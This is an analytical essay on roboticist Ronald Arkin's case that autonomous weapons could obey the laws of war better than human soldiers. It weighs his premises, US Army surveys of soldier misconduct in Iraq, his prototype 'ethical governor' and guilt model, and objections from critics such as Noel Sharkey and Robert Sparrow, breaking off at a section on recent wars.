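# Ronald Arkin's argument that autonomous robots could behave more ethically than human soldiers

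## Arkin's argument and the limits he set on it

Ronald Arkin (born 1949) is an American roboticist who argues that armed robots could one day obey the laws of war better than human soldiers, and that fewer civilians would die as a result. He directed the Mobile Robot Laboratory at the Georgia Institute of Technology from 1987 to 2022, according to his IEEE Computer Society speaker's profile, *Ronald Arkin*, and is now professor emeritus there. The US Army Research Office paid for his early work on the subject. His curriculum vitae, Georgia Tech's *Ronald Craig Arkin*, lists a $290,437 grant for July 2006 to June 2009, titled "An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment". He published a book, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, in 2009, and his later articles draw on it heavily. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems*, a sympathetic essay, calls his case "by far the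 most compelling" of the arguments that such weapons could bring moral gains.

Arkin's argument concerns lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once someone has given them a mission. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), he explained that roboticists use "autonomy" to mean this ability, without implying free will or moral agency. In a chapter for the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs, UNODA (2017), he compared the robot with a soldier, since commanders set the mission for both, and both must then follow the law and their orders. Weapons with some of this ability have existed for decades. The Phalanx gun on warships finds, tracks and fires on its targets by itself, and Arkin also counts Patriot missile batteries, anti-tank mines and some loitering munitions. Governments still disagree about how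 to regulate autonomous weapons. Foulkes (2026), in *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'*, reported in November that the United States, Russia and Israel were resisting legally binding controls at negotiations in Geneva.

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the laws of war, consists of the treaties and customs that govern conduct in war. Its rule of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objects, not civilians. Its rule of proportionality forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) defines proportionality more loosely, as using no more force than the objective requires, which omits civilian harm. IHL also protects people who are *hors de combat*, meaning out of the fight through surrender, wounds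 or capture, from attack. Rules of engagement are a military's own orders on when and how its troops may use force. They may be stricter than the law but not looser.

### The argument

Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), set out most of the argument, and the 2013 essay supplied the last step. As a list of premises it runs:

1. Wars will continue, and armies will eventually use autonomous robots in them.
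2. Soldiers under the stress of combat break the laws of war persistently, in spite of training and legislation.
3. Engineers can build robots that lack some of the causes of those violations, such as fear, anger and the need to stay alive.
4. Robots could therefore eventually comply with IHL better than soldiers do in comparable circumstances.
5. If they do, using them spares civilians, and using them may become a moral duty.

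Arkin regrets the forecast in Premise 1. "I abhor warfare," he told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution before a debate at the UN in Geneva, and he has often written that he hopes nobody will ever need these weapons. His argument still depends heavily on the premise, because the comparison between robots and soldiers would be much less urgent if a treaty could keep autonomous weapons out of armies' hands. Arkin doubts that anyone could enforce such a treaty.

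He supports premise 2 with the long history of atrocities and a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq. In the 2010 article he also lists explanations for war crimes from military lawyers and historians. These include revenge for heavy losses, frustration and pleasure in killing, none of which a machine need have. But they also include unclear orders, an enemy nobody can identify, and pressure from above for a high body count. A robot would face those too, so the argument is strongest for crimes that stem from the soldier's own state of mind.

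Premise 4 requires a robot to do better than human soldiers, not to be perfect, and the 2013 essay adds that it should do so without fighting less effectively. Arkin (2015), in *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computer scientists, called the human record an "unfortunate low bar". Premise 4 does not follow from premise 3 alone. A machine free of rage might still mistake a farmer's shovel for a rifle, and removing the human causes of error does not prevent errors that only machines make.

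Arkin takes the duty in premise 5 from an opponent of autonomous weapons, Human Rights Watch, which by his account had treated the use of precision-guided munitions in cities as a moral imperative. He found this hard to reconcile with its call in November 2012 to ban autonomous weapons before research had shown whether they could protect civilians better. By 2015 he was suggesting that the weapons may in effect be "mobile precision-guided munitions". The analogy holds to the extent that, if guided bombs are justified by the lives they save, the same reasoning justifies any weapon that saves as many. But a person chooses the target of a guided bomb, while an autonomous weapon selects its own, so an organisation can consistently support guidance and oppose letting weapons choose their targets.

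### Six reasons to expect better conduct

Arkin supports the step to premise 4 with six reasons, which he has repeated in nearly the same words since 2010.

Of Arkin's reasons, the one that needs the least new technology is that a robot does not have to protect itself. A soldier who cannot tell whether the figure in a doorway is armed risks death by waiting to find out. A robot can wait, move closer, or let the other side shoot first, and its commander can sacrifice it. Arkin contrasts a policy of shooting first and asking questions later with the doctor's maxim "first, do no harm". This advantage depends on the commander being willing to lose an expensive machine to protect a stranger.

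Robots may also come to see better than people. Arkin points to progress in electro-optics, in radar that penetrates walls, and in acoustic and seismic sensing. These sensors would help more with finding people than with knowing who they are, since radar that detects a man behind a wall does not show whether he is a fighter. The 2010 article lists telling combatants from civilians among the "daunting problems remaining".

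Arkin also argues that designers can build robots without the anger and frustration that cloud a soldier's judgement. He quotes the philosopher Michael Walzer on how fear and hysteria in combat push people towards "criminal behavior". But Arkin would not exclude emotion entirely. In 2010 he listed "affective processing" among the work still to be done. This software counterpart to moral emotion would help to adjust a robot's constraints after it had broken a norm.

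The fourth reason is a failing that psychologists call scenario fulfilment. People under stress fit new information into what they already believe, and they distort or ignore whatever contradicts it. Arkin's example is the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A crew that expects an attack may mistake an approaching aircraft for the attacker and then interpret later reports to fit that belief, even reports that should overturn it. In the 2010 article, Arkin cites the political scientist Scott Sagan and partly blames scenario fulfilment for the shootdown. In the 2013 essay, he makes the stronger claim that such failings led to it.

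The crew of the Vincennes settled early on a classification and discounted later readings. Arkin writes that robots "need not be vulnerable" to this error, by which he means that designers could build robots that avoid it. A program could also be built that makes the same error. The Vincennes case is an example of how people go wrong, and it doesn't establish whether a machine in the same position would have held its fire.

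Arkin's fifth reason is that a machine can combine data from many sensors and intelligence sources, including human ones, far faster than a person can before deciding to fire. This speed is hard to reconcile with a safeguard he later proposed, that people should be able to override the weapon while it operates. He cites a forecast that weapons will become too fast and too numerous for humans to direct, and an operator who cannot follow what the machine is doing can make little use of an override.

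Finally, a robot in a mixed team could watch everyone's conduct, including its human comrades', and report violations. Arkin thinks its presence alone might restrain them, though he lists effects on squad cohesion among the objections he has to meet. An unarmed robot could do this job as well as an armed one, so the argument supports putting robots on the battlefield much more than it supports letting them fire.

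### The limits

Arkin attaches conditions that narrow his claim considerably. First, he does not believe that a robot will ever behave with perfect ethics in battle, as he said in 2010 and has repeated since. He accepts that some civilians would still die through a machine's mistakes, and requires only that fewer die than if human soldiers were fighting.

Arkin also does not expect robots to behave better than soldiers soon. In notes for the public radio programme The World, written shortly before his 2009 book came out, he placed the robots in "the so-called war after next". In his 2013 essay he called better-than-human conduct attainable, "but not soon and not easily". He had set out the obstacles in his 2010 article. Someone has to turn treaties and battlefield ethics into rules a machine can reason with in real time, guarantee that it stays within them, and settle who is responsible for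 the machine before it leaves on a mission. In the 2013 essay he added the difficulty of recognising people who are *hors de combat*. Arkin described his own laboratory's work, which includes a prototype "ethical governor" for blocking unlawful attacks, as "baby-steps".

Arkin's argument relies mainly on what he calls bounded morality, an idea for which he cites the ethicists Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen. It means that a machine keeps to moral standards only within the narrow situations it was designed for. A robot that guards a fence needs to respond properly to whatever can happen there, but it does not need a full human conscience. In 2015 Arkin named three suitable missions: clearing rooms, countersniper operations, and guarding the perimeter of a demilitarised zone, a strip of land from which opposing sides have agreed to keep their forces. The demilitarised zone fits the idea well,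 since few people have any ordinary reason to be there. Room clearing fits it less well, because the mission does not limit whom the robot might encounter, and a room in a town may hold a family.

Arkin would also limit the robots to high-intensity war between states. He would keep them out of counterinsurgency, where fighters live among civilians, so that they would meet fewer civilians. In 2013 he acknowledged that this excluded most of the fighting then going on. The restriction also creates a difficulty for premise 2, because the argument needs to compare robots and soldiers in "comparable circumstances." His most detailed figures on soldiers come from Iraq, where American troops were fighting insurgents, and soldiers might behave better or worse in the kind of war where the robots would serve.

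Arkin also argued that robots should fight alongside soldiers. He wrote for The World that they should not, "and likely could not, replace soldiers one-for-one". A human remains responsible for what the weapon does, because the machine is not a moral agent. Fighting alongside soldiers creates a problem that Arkin does not discuss in these pieces. A robot on its own can hold fire when a target is uncertain, because only the robot is at risk. When soldiers are beside it, holding fire may get them killed, which brings back part of the pressure to shoot first.

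### From 2010 to 2026

The radio notes from about 2009 already confined the robots to specialised missions away from large concentrations of civilians, so the limits were not a retreat under criticism. The main change over the following years was in whom Arkin was arguing against. The 2010 article, written for a journal of military ethics, makes a case for research and does not discuss a ban. By 2013 Human Rights Watch, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control and Article 36 had called for one, and that year's essay is largely a reply. In it, Arkin keeps the six reasons, adds the possible moral duty, gives prominence to bounded morality and the restriction to interstate war, and supports a moratorium instead of a ban.

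The 2015 piece was one side of a printed debate about banning the weapons. It lists the limits, introduces the human override, and discusses weapons that decide when not to fire, such as a cruise missile that could take account of its surroundings. The UNODA chapter, published two years later, repeats the six reasons but drops the moral duty and the dispute with the campaigners. Much of it surveys other researchers' attempts to build ethical constraints into robots, including undersea vehicles that keep out of forbidden areas and small robots that help to care for the elderly. Arkin judged the field to be in "very early stages of basic research" and put use in battle at "a decade or two away", or between 2027 and 2037.

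Arkin has continued to make the case since 2020. In a Boston Globe opinion piece, *The question of autonomous systems is not why but how*, Arkin (2020) gave five of the six reasons, leaving out scenario fulfilment, and wrote that the weapons should be banned if they cannot reduce civilian harm. In earlier pieces he mostly asked whether robots would adhere to IHL better than soldiers. Here he required them to outperform soldiers on civilian casualties, and presented this as what he had "long argued". A robot could comply with the law better than soldiers do and still kill as many civilians, because the law permits some attacks that kill civilians, provided that the expected harm is not excessive.

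According to the IEEE Computer Society, a lecture Arkin offered between 2023 and 2025 repeated the comparison with precision-guided munitions and included a warning that hasty deployment could lead to "dystopian futures". In 2025, Arkin and colleagues at Penn State University and the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, funded by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, proposed scoring an autonomous weapon by running it through many simulated variants of a mission. A score of zero marks an illegal use, one marks bare legal compliance as a military lawyer defines it, and higher numbers are percentage improvements on that. The stated purpose is still to reduce civilian harm, but the baseline is now the legal minimum, and the score as they describe it involves no comparison with soldiers. Georgia Tech's list of publications includes a July 2025 talk in Osaka whose title turned his thesis into a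 question, "Are reductions in noncombatant casualties achievable?", and a further conference paper, from April 2026, on quantifying the ethical difficulty of missions.

Arkin's opponents object to different parts of his argument. Paul Scharre, who served as a sniper in Afghanistan, argued in an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez that human judgement, even with its flaws, is the only thing that keeps war from losing its humanity. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) identifies the core objection of the technology's critics as the claim that computers will not be able to tell lawful from unlawful targets reliably. Peter Asaro of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, one of the campaigners in the Future of Life Institute's *Six Experts Explain the Killer Robots Debate*, raises human dignity, a concern that a lower death toll would not resolve.

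## What surveys of soldiers show about misconduct in war

Arkin's second premise, that soldiers under the stress of combat persistently break the laws of war, depends heavily on one survey. In 2006 the US Army sent its fourth Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT-IV) to Iraq at the request of the commanding general there. Between 28 August and 3 October, 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines filled in its anonymous questionnaire. The team's mission was to assess the troops' mental health, examine their care and recommend improvements, according to the Office of the U.S. Army Surgeon General's *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* (2006). It was also the first of these teams to ask about ethics. Harben (2007) explained in the Army's announcement of the results, *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released*, that commanders in Iraq wanted to improve ethics training.

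The respondents were probably not typical of the whole force. According to officials cited in Jelinek's *Stress linked to battlefield misconduct* (Associated Press, 2007), the study drew on the units with the most exposure to combat. The ethics questions were also new. A fifth team repeated them in 2007. Its report, the Office of the U.S. Army Surgeon General's *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) V Operation Iraqi Freedom 06-08* (2008), cautioned that nobody had validated the questions and that no norms existed for interpreting the answers.

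### What the troops admitted and what they thought

Arkin copied twelve findings from the 2006 survey into his 2010 article, some about what troops had done and others about what they believed. The fullest published figures on conduct are in *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment*, a Lancet paper by Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues (2011), who were mostly military doctors and psychologists. Of the soldiers surveyed, 37% said they had insulted or cursed civilians to their faces, 13% said they had unnecessarily damaged or destroyed property, and 6% said they had unnecessarily hit or kicked a civilian. Some also reported misconduct by others in their unit: 11% said that members had "modified" the rules of engagement to accomplish a mission, and 6% said that members had ignored them.

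On questions about attitudes, only 47% of soldiers and 38% of Marines agreed that all noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect, and 17% of each group thought that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. When the Pentagon released the survey, Human Rights First, a New York advocacy group, reported that 41% of soldiers and 44% of Marines supported torture to save a comrade's life, and that about a quarter of each group said they would risk their own safety to help a noncombatant in danger.

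These attitudes are weak evidence of conduct. The 2007 team noted that psychologists have found only a loose link between people's beliefs and their actions, so it concentrated on reported behaviour. About 10% of those surveyed admitted mistreating noncombatants, which the team defined as needlessly damaging property or hitting or kicking someone. An official defending the Army therefore went too far in saying, in the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*, that the troops who had such thoughts did not act on them.

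Published figures conflict on how many soldiers would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent civilian, one of the most quoted survey questions. Arkin writes that 45% of soldiers and 60% of Marines did not agree that they would, which matches the results as the Army first presented them. Human Rights First listed 55% of soldiers and 40% of Marines as willing to report, and *The Importance of Combat Ethics Training* (Clark 2009) reproduces a slide with the same 55% figure from an April 2007 briefing to the head of the Marine Corps. But Warner and colleagues put the share of soldiers willing to report at 44% (581 of 1,320).

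Confusion between the 45% who would not report and the 44% who would might explain one discrepancy, but not the others. Arkin's figure for soldiers willing to report needless damage to property is 43%, against 31% in the Lancet paper. The admitted acts differ too. By the Lancet count, the 173 soldiers who had damaged property make up 9.8% of the 1,767 respondents, which leaves almost no room within the Army's "approximately 10%" for Marines or for soldiers who only hit someone. The later figures are worse on all three points, and neither the Lancet paper nor the 2007 team's report explains why. Arkin used the milder figures, so if the later ones are right, he understated his case. In both sets of figures, those who "did not agree" include people who chose the neutral answer on a five-point scale, so it would be wrong to say that all of them would have kept quiet.

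### From the survey to the robot

None of this shows how often American troops killed civilians unlawfully. The team did not ask respondents whether they had done so, only what they would do if a comrade had. Arkin's argument is about decisions to fire, not about cursing at people or kicking them. Troops who lose control in small ways may well be more likely to do so with a rifle, but the survey doesn't test that. Arkin also cites a 1975 sociological study of Vietnam that does cover killing. All the men in heavy combat, a third of those in moderate combat and 8% of those in light combat had either seen atrocities or committed or abetted the murder of noncombatants. These figures combine witnesses with those who took part, so a single massacre seen by a whole company would count many times.

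The survey also covers only American troops in one war, a counterinsurgency, whereas Arkin intends his robots for wars between states. Other armies may behave much worse, which would help his case. The survey compares soldiers only with other soldiers. To show that a robot would do better, Arkin would need a rate for both soldiers and robots, such as unlawful attacks per decision to fire. Such a rate can't be calculated from the survey, because it counts people who admitted an act at least once.

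Heather Roff, a political scientist who works on autonomous weapons, thought that Arkin and others had read the figures too pessimistically. She replied in *Ethical Robots on the Battlefield?* (2017), a post on the blog Duck of Minerva, that about 90% of the troops had reported no mistreatment, although insurgents were hiding among civilians and American ground forces were taking heavy casualties. She added that surveys can't easily measure abuses that soldiers chose not to commit.

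Roff wrote that 53% of troops agreed that noncombatants deserve dignity and respect, but 53% is the share of soldiers who did not agree, and the share among Marines was 62%. She also counted neutral answers as disagreement with the statement that civilians should be treated as insurgents. Her main point still holds, since a large majority admitted to none of the kinds of abuse that the Army counted as mistreatment. But it weakens Arkin's argument less than she supposed, because he only needs the share of soldiers who are abusive to be larger than the share of cases in which a robot would go wrong. Neither Roff nor Arkin had a figure for robots.

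### Whether training changes the picture

In 2010 Arkin concluded that it "seems unrealistic to expect normal human beings" to follow the laws of war amid the horror of battle, "even when trained". Warner and colleagues published evidence against this a year later. The 2007 survey had found soldiers' conduct much the same as in 2006, and the general commanding a division in Iraq responded by ordering ethics training for everyone under him. Officers taught their immediate subordinates, who taught theirs, in small groups and from a common script. In each session of 60 to 90 minutes, the leader showed short clips from war films and the group discussed what they would have done. The clips included a village search from *Platoon* and a scene from *Black Hawk Down* in which soldiers must decide whether a child is a combatant.

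The researchers compared two random samples from one brigade of about 3,500 soldiers. The first was 397 soldiers who had answered the 2007 survey three to four months into a 15-month deployment. The second was 421 soldiers, out of 500 invited, who answered three to four months after the training. The table shows their answers alongside those from the two surveys of soldiers across Iraq.

| Soldiers who said they... | Iraq, 2006 (1,320) | Iraq, 2007 (2,195) | Brigade before training (397) | Brigade after training (421) |
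|---|---|---|---|---|
| insulted or cursed civilians | 37% | 34% | 29.7% | 20.7% |
| damaged property needlessly | 13% | 14% | 13.6% | 5.0% |
| hit or kicked a civilian needlessly | 6% | 6% | 6.1% | 3.3% |
| would report mistreatment of a civilian | 36% | 34% | 36.0% | 58.9% |
| would report injury or killing of a civilian | 44% | 41% | 41.6% | 64.4% |

The fall in property damage and the rise in willingness to report are both too large to put down to chance, but the fall in hitting and kicking, from 24 soldiers to 14, could be due to chance. The share of soldiers who had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond fell from 30.0% to 11.2%. In 2006, 28% of soldiers had said the same, and Arkin lists that figure among the human failings. At least part of that failing was ignorance, which an hour's discussion seems able to reduce.

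A before-and-after comparison cannot show that the training caused the change. The whole division received the training, so the researchers had no untrained brigade for comparison. The two surveys were anonymous, so they could not match individuals across them, and they relied on what soldiers chose to admit. Soldiers whose commander had recently told them he expected violations to be reported may also have given the answers they thought were expected.

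The timing of the surveys is another problem. The 2007 team found that misconduct rose until about the ninth or tenth month of a deployment and then declined, and the second sample was surveyed around then or shortly after. The decline could have improved the second survey's results, but troops across Iraq still reported more misconduct late in a deployment than at the start, so time alone should have made the brigade's answers worse. The amount of fighting may matter more. According to the paper, soldiers reported combat experiences over the whole deployment, but in the second survey they reported misconduct only for the previous three months. Half of the first sample had been attacked or ambushed within the first few months, and the share was still only 51% in the second sample, many months later. This would fit with most of the brigade's fighting having come early. If it did, the soldiers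 may have behaved better partly because they were under less strain.

Even so, the study makes Arkin's pessimism, as he stated it, hard to defend. Soldiers' conduct is not a fixed standard for robots to meet, and an army that wants fewer abuses can try training, which is cheap, well before any robot is ready. The study does not show that training solves the problem. After it, more than a third of the soldiers still did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing a civilian, and the results do not cover the split-second decision to shoot.

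### Anger and combat

The surveys better support Arkin's claims about the causes of misconduct. Harben reported that in the 2006 survey, soldiers with high levels of anger, and those who had seen heavy combat, were nearly twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants as those with low levels of anger or combat. When Warner and colleagues tested several possible causes together, including post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), depression, rank, age and time spent off base, only combat exposure still predicted mistreatment. Each point on their 45-point scale of combat exposure raised the odds by about 7%, so ten points roughly doubled them, though the estimate depends on only 28 soldiers who admitted mistreatment. Wilk, Bliese and colleagues (2013), in *Unethical battlefield conduct reported by soldiers serving in the Iraq War*, found that aggression had the strongest association with misconduct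 (coefficient 0.30), followed by witnessing atrocities (0.14) and fighting (0.13), while PTSD had hardly any association (0.04).

These results fit an argument for machines that do not get angry and are not affected by earlier firefights. The 2007 survey also found that soldiers insulted civilians more as their first months in Iraq went by. The team identified several experiences that could each explain the increase, including being under threat and unable to respond because of the rules of engagement. Restrictions meant to protect civilians may therefore have made some soldiers more hostile to them. This finding fits the argument even better, because a robot would follow the same restrictions without resentment.

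Anger and combat explain only part of the misconduct. Fighting became less intense between the two surveys, but admitted mistreatment did not fall. The share of junior soldiers who had been attacked or ambushed dropped from 66% to 52%, adjusted for time in Iraq. Leadership also mattered. In the 2006 survey, a third of Marines and more than a quarter of soldiers did not agree that sergeants and officers had clearly forbidden the mistreatment of noncombatants. Commanders who give their troops vague rules could be just as lax about the constraints they put into a robot.

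### Killing as policy

Many of the reasons Arkin lists for the killing of civilians in war have little to do with a soldier's state of mind. He takes twelve reasons from Hugo Slim, a scholar of humanitarian ethics. Revenge and the lust for power are emotional, and recklessness, in the sense of shooting at anything that moves, often is. Six others are closer to policy. Armies and armed groups kill civilians to wipe out a people, to force a population into obedience, or because the killing is militarily useful. They also do it because they are too weak to win otherwise, to remove people who might fight later, or because they regard whole groups as a necessary sacrifice. The remaining three are profit, the division of a population into good and bad people, and "reluctant killing" through accident or as collateral damage.

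Arkin replies that such thinking is alien to artificial intelligence and will probably remain so. This is reasonable as a claim about a robot's own motives, but a weapon does not need to share the motives of the people who use it. A government that has decided to empty a village needs weapons that fire where they are directed, and robots that feel no fear might do this more reliably than frightened conscripts. Replacing soldiers with robots that feel no anger therefore addresses revenge and spontaneous cruelty, but not atrocities committed as deliberate policy.

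Some atrocities result from both anger and orders. At My Lai in Vietnam in 1968, American soldiers who had recently lost comrades to mines and booby traps killed hundreds of villagers. Lieutenant William Calley ordered his men to shoot people they were guarding, and some refused. A helicopter pilot, Hugh Thompson, landed between the troops and a group of villagers and arranged for other helicopters to fly them out. Troops without anger might have killed fewer people that day, but they would still have had to disobey Calley to stop the shootings he ordered.

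### Mercy and refusal

As part of its 2012 case for banning autonomous weapons, Human Rights Watch argued that compassion makes people reluctant to kill. It also argued that soldiers told to fire on their own people may refuse or turn against the ruler who gave the order, a risk that a dictator with autonomous weapons would not face.

The surveys offer some evidence that soldiers restrain one another. In Warner's first sample, 34 of 397 soldiers had seen a member of their unit mistreat a noncombatant, and 20 said they had stopped a comrade from doing so. The two groups may not overlap exactly, but intervention was evidently not rare. Arkin also cites evidence that soldiers are reluctant to kill. According to the US Army historian S.L.A. Marshall, only 15% of the men he studied in the Second World War had fired at enemy positions during an engagement, although 80% had had the chance. Historians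 have since disputed whether Marshall had systematic data to support this figure. Arkin uses it to show how hard it is to turn people into fighters, but it fits awkwardly with his picture of soldiers as prone to atrocity. If Marshall was even partly right, many soldiers avoid shooting at enemies they are legally allowed to kill, and the same reluctance presumably protects some civilians.

Arkin answers that robots could refuse orders too. The legal constraints coded into his prototype ethical governor would in principle stop an unlawful attack no matter who ordered it. He has also worked on a software model of guilt. A working constraint would apply every time, which is an advantage over relying on soldiers to refuse. Soldiers who disobey risk punishment and the contempt of their comrades, and most of the soldiers at My Lai did not disobey.

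Whether the constraint applies depends on the people who install it. An army that wants to obey the law, but whose soldiers sometimes break it, has good reason to leave the constraint in place, and Arkin seems to have this kind of army in mind. A government that intends to kill civilians can leave the constraint out or rewrite it. If it relies on human troops, it has to find enough people willing to do the killing, and it can't be certain in advance that they will.

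## Whether machines could follow the laws of war better than soldiers

Arkin's fourth premise, that robots could eventually obey IHL better than soldiers, rests partly on software that his laboratory wrote for the US Army. Its main component is the ethical governor, a program that sits between a robot's control system and its weapons and blocks any attack that fails a series of legal checks. Arkin took the name from James Watt's governor, which kept steam engines running within safe limits.

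### The ethical governor

Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2012), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, describe how the checks work. When the control system proposes an attack, the governor converts sensor readings and mission data into true-or-false statements, such as whether the target is inside the permitted zone or close to a medical facility. It lets the attack go ahead only if four conditions hold:

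1. The robot has identified the target with enough certainty.
2. No prohibition applies. The programmers write these from IHL and the rules of engagement.
3. At least one obligation to attack applies. In his UNODA chapter, Arkin explains that this has to come from a human commander.
4. Some choice of weapon, aim and release position would destroy the target without causing more civilian harm than its military importance justifies.

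If any condition fails, the robot does not fire. The third condition makes the governor stricter than the law, which allows soldiers to attack many targets without being ordered to.

In one simulation, loosely based on a real event, a drone flies a set route with permission to attack enemy troops inside marked zones. It finds enemy soldiers at a funeral in one of these zones, and the control system proposes an attack, as the researchers had programmed it to do for any identified enemy. The governor records that the drone has identified the target and that the target is near a cemetery, which the software classes as a cultural landmark. This combination triggers a prohibition, so the governor blocks the attack and reports the reason to the drone's planning software, which can then inform the human commander.

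The result is humane, but it depends on the cemetery being in the drone's data. The software cannot recognize a funeral. If the drone had found the same mourners on the road an hour earlier, this prohibition would not have applied, and their safety would have depended on the fourth check, which requires the drone to detect and count the civilians among them.

Another simulation tested that fourth check. The drone found an enemy convoy near a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. The governor searched through release positions, rejected those that would damage either building, and chose one from which a 500-pound bomb would destroy the convoy but might kill the people in the taxi. It accepted that risk because the convoy's rating on a five-point scale of military importance allowed limited civilian harm. The researchers had invented the scale and the weapon data for the demonstration.

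### The guilt model

A second program keeps a running score that the researchers call guilt, though they make clear that the robot feels nothing. After each attack, the program compares the damage with the robot's forecast and raises the score if the damage was worse. As the score passes set thresholds, the robot loses the use of its weapons, starting with the most destructive. The score cannot fall during a mission, although a human operator can override it.

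In the demonstration, a robot helicopter drops a guided bomb, expecting no civilian harm. Ground forces then find two dead civilians, and the robot detects a badly damaged building. Each civilian death adds 1 point, the failure to predict deaths adds 50, and the failure to predict damage to the building adds 25. The program multiplies the total by 0.75 because the mission is of medium importance:

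0.75 × [(2 × 1) + (1 × 50) + (1 × 25)] = 57.75

That is enough to disable the guided bombs. The helicopter attacks its next target with missiles and again unexpectedly kills civilians. Its score reaches the maximum of 100, which disables all its weapons.

The researchers chose the weights arbitrarily, as a proof of concept, but the structure of the calculation matters more than the numbers. The program penalises bad forecasts much more than deaths, and if the robot correctly predicts that an attack will kill civilians, its self-assessment adds nothing to the score. The same mistake counts half as much on a high-importance mission as on a low-importance one. The program can also act only on harm that someone discovers. In the demonstration, friendly troops were close enough to find the bodies, but a drone deep in enemy territory would often have no such troops nearby.

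### What the simulations took for granted

*An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009), Arkin's final report to the Army, describes both programs as prototypes that his team demonstrated in its own simulator, MissionLab. The demonstrations show that such rules can be coded and that the software applies them as intended when its information is correct, but not how often a robot's information would be correct. The researchers assumed accurate identification of targets, which they described as "currently beyond the state-of-the-art in most situations". Arkin expected better sensors and faster processing to solve the problem eventually.

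This assumption covers most of what premise 4 is meant to establish. If a robot mistakes a farmer for a fighter, it will run every check as if the farmer were a fighter, and the governor will approve the shot unless some other rule forbids it.

### The critics' case

Noel Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield, made this his main objection. In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012), he called the governor a "back-end system" that relied on sensing technology nobody had yet developed. He was right that the governor could not tell a combatant from a civilian, but he went too far in adding that it had no means of inference, since the prototype did draw logical conclusions from its data.

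Sharkey argued that robots lack three things they need for distinction. Their sensors may detect a human being but reveal little else. Programmers also have no definition of a civilian that they can code, because the 1977 treaty that protects civilians defines them only as people who are not combatants. And robots lack the common sense and battlefield awareness that soldiers use to fill the gap. His example is the Harpy, an Israeli weapon that circles until it detects a radar signal, checks the signal against a database and dives on the source if it is not friendly. Its sensor cannot distinguish a radar at an anti-aircraft battery from one on the roof of a school.

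In *Robots and respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2016) pointed out that a robot hunting armed men must be able to tell a rifle from a metal tube or a folded umbrella while moving, from any angle and in poor light. Sparrow accepted that better cameras and software might solve this problem. But in many war zones men carry weapons as a matter of honour, so even a perfect image of a man with a rifle does not show whether he is a fighter. Judging that depends on where he is, what he is doing and what is happening politically in the area.

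People who are *hors de combat* are even harder for a robot to recognise. A robot could learn to recognise a white flag, and some writers have proposed electronic beacons that soldiers could switch on to surrender. But an unconscious soldier can use neither, and Sparrow noted that he may look much like one lying in ambush. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* explains that the law still protects him, because the treaty covers anyone who "should be recognized" as out of the fight, whatever the attacker believes. A weapon that cannot recognise such people must therefore operate under limits that keep it from attacking them.

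Soldiers also get these cases wrong. A ground robot that doesn't need to protect itself can approach a motionless man and wait to see whether he moves. Only some autonomous weapons have this advantage, since a missile, for example, can't wait.

### Proportionality

Sharkey divided proportionality into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is choosing the weapon and aim that do the least harm, and the US military already had software for this. He imagined an attack near a school with 200 children in which such software reduces the deaths to 50. The hard problem is deciding whether to attack at all when 50 children will die. Sparrow wrote that the answer depends on things such as what the attack would achieve, whether another method or another day would work as well, and how the enemy would respond. He thought a computer would need human-level general intelligence to weigh all this.

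Arkin's governor contains a limit on civilian harm for each level of military importance, but people have to do the hard part beforehand by setting the limits and rating the targets. This may be enough to satisfy the law. A contributor to Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, argued that a weapon need only be used lawfully given what is known when it is deployed, so a commander can make the judgement before sending it out. The contributor added that a South Korean sentry robot in the demilitarised zone can reportedly choose and attack targets by itself, but that its operators use a mode in which it must consult them first.

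A judgement made in advance becomes less reliable as time passes. A commander who sends a weapon against a column of tanks ten minutes away knows roughly what it will find. If the weapon patrols for two days, a bridge that was vital on the first morning may no longer matter, and refugees may have started crossing it. Arkin has suggested letting a human supervisor intervene, but Sparrow objected that this gives up the independence from radio links and the speed that make autonomy attractive to armies. He also doubted that a robot with poor judgement could tell when it needed help. A robot can be programmed to request help when its confidence in an identification is low, but this does not prevent mistakes it makes with high confidence.

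### Submarines, aircraft and tanks

Sparrow nevertheless conceded much to Arkin. Few civilians are present when one submarine hunts another. Warplanes, air defences and artillery are fairly easy to tell from civilian objects, and tanks have different shapes and heat signatures from cars and trucks. Sparrow wrote that existing systems could already make such distinctions reliably, and that autonomous weapons might even make them better than people. Some difficulties remain, since a crippled warship whose crew is trying to keep it afloat may look the same on radar as one ready to fight. But he rejected the claim that autonomous weapons are inherently indiscriminate.

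The concession fits poorly with Arkin's own proposals. Two of the three missions he named in 2015, clearing rooms and hunting snipers, involve fighting infantry, often in towns, which is where Sparrow thought lawful use unlikely for the foreseeable future. The concession also weakens the link between premises 2 and 4. Arkin's survey evidence concerns troops who abused civilians they met on the streets of Iraq, and submarine crews have no such encounters. Where machines would find the law easiest to follow, soldiers have fewer opportunities to break it, so machines have less room to improve on their conduct. Arkin's argument is most plausible for the errors that remain, which are honest misidentifications under pressure, as in the case of the Vincennes.

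### Evidence from recent wars

Reports on AI in current wars often group weapons that select their own targets with software that recommends targets to people. Only weapons that select their own targets can test Arkin's claim, because when a person approves each target, the result reflects human judgement as well as the machine's.

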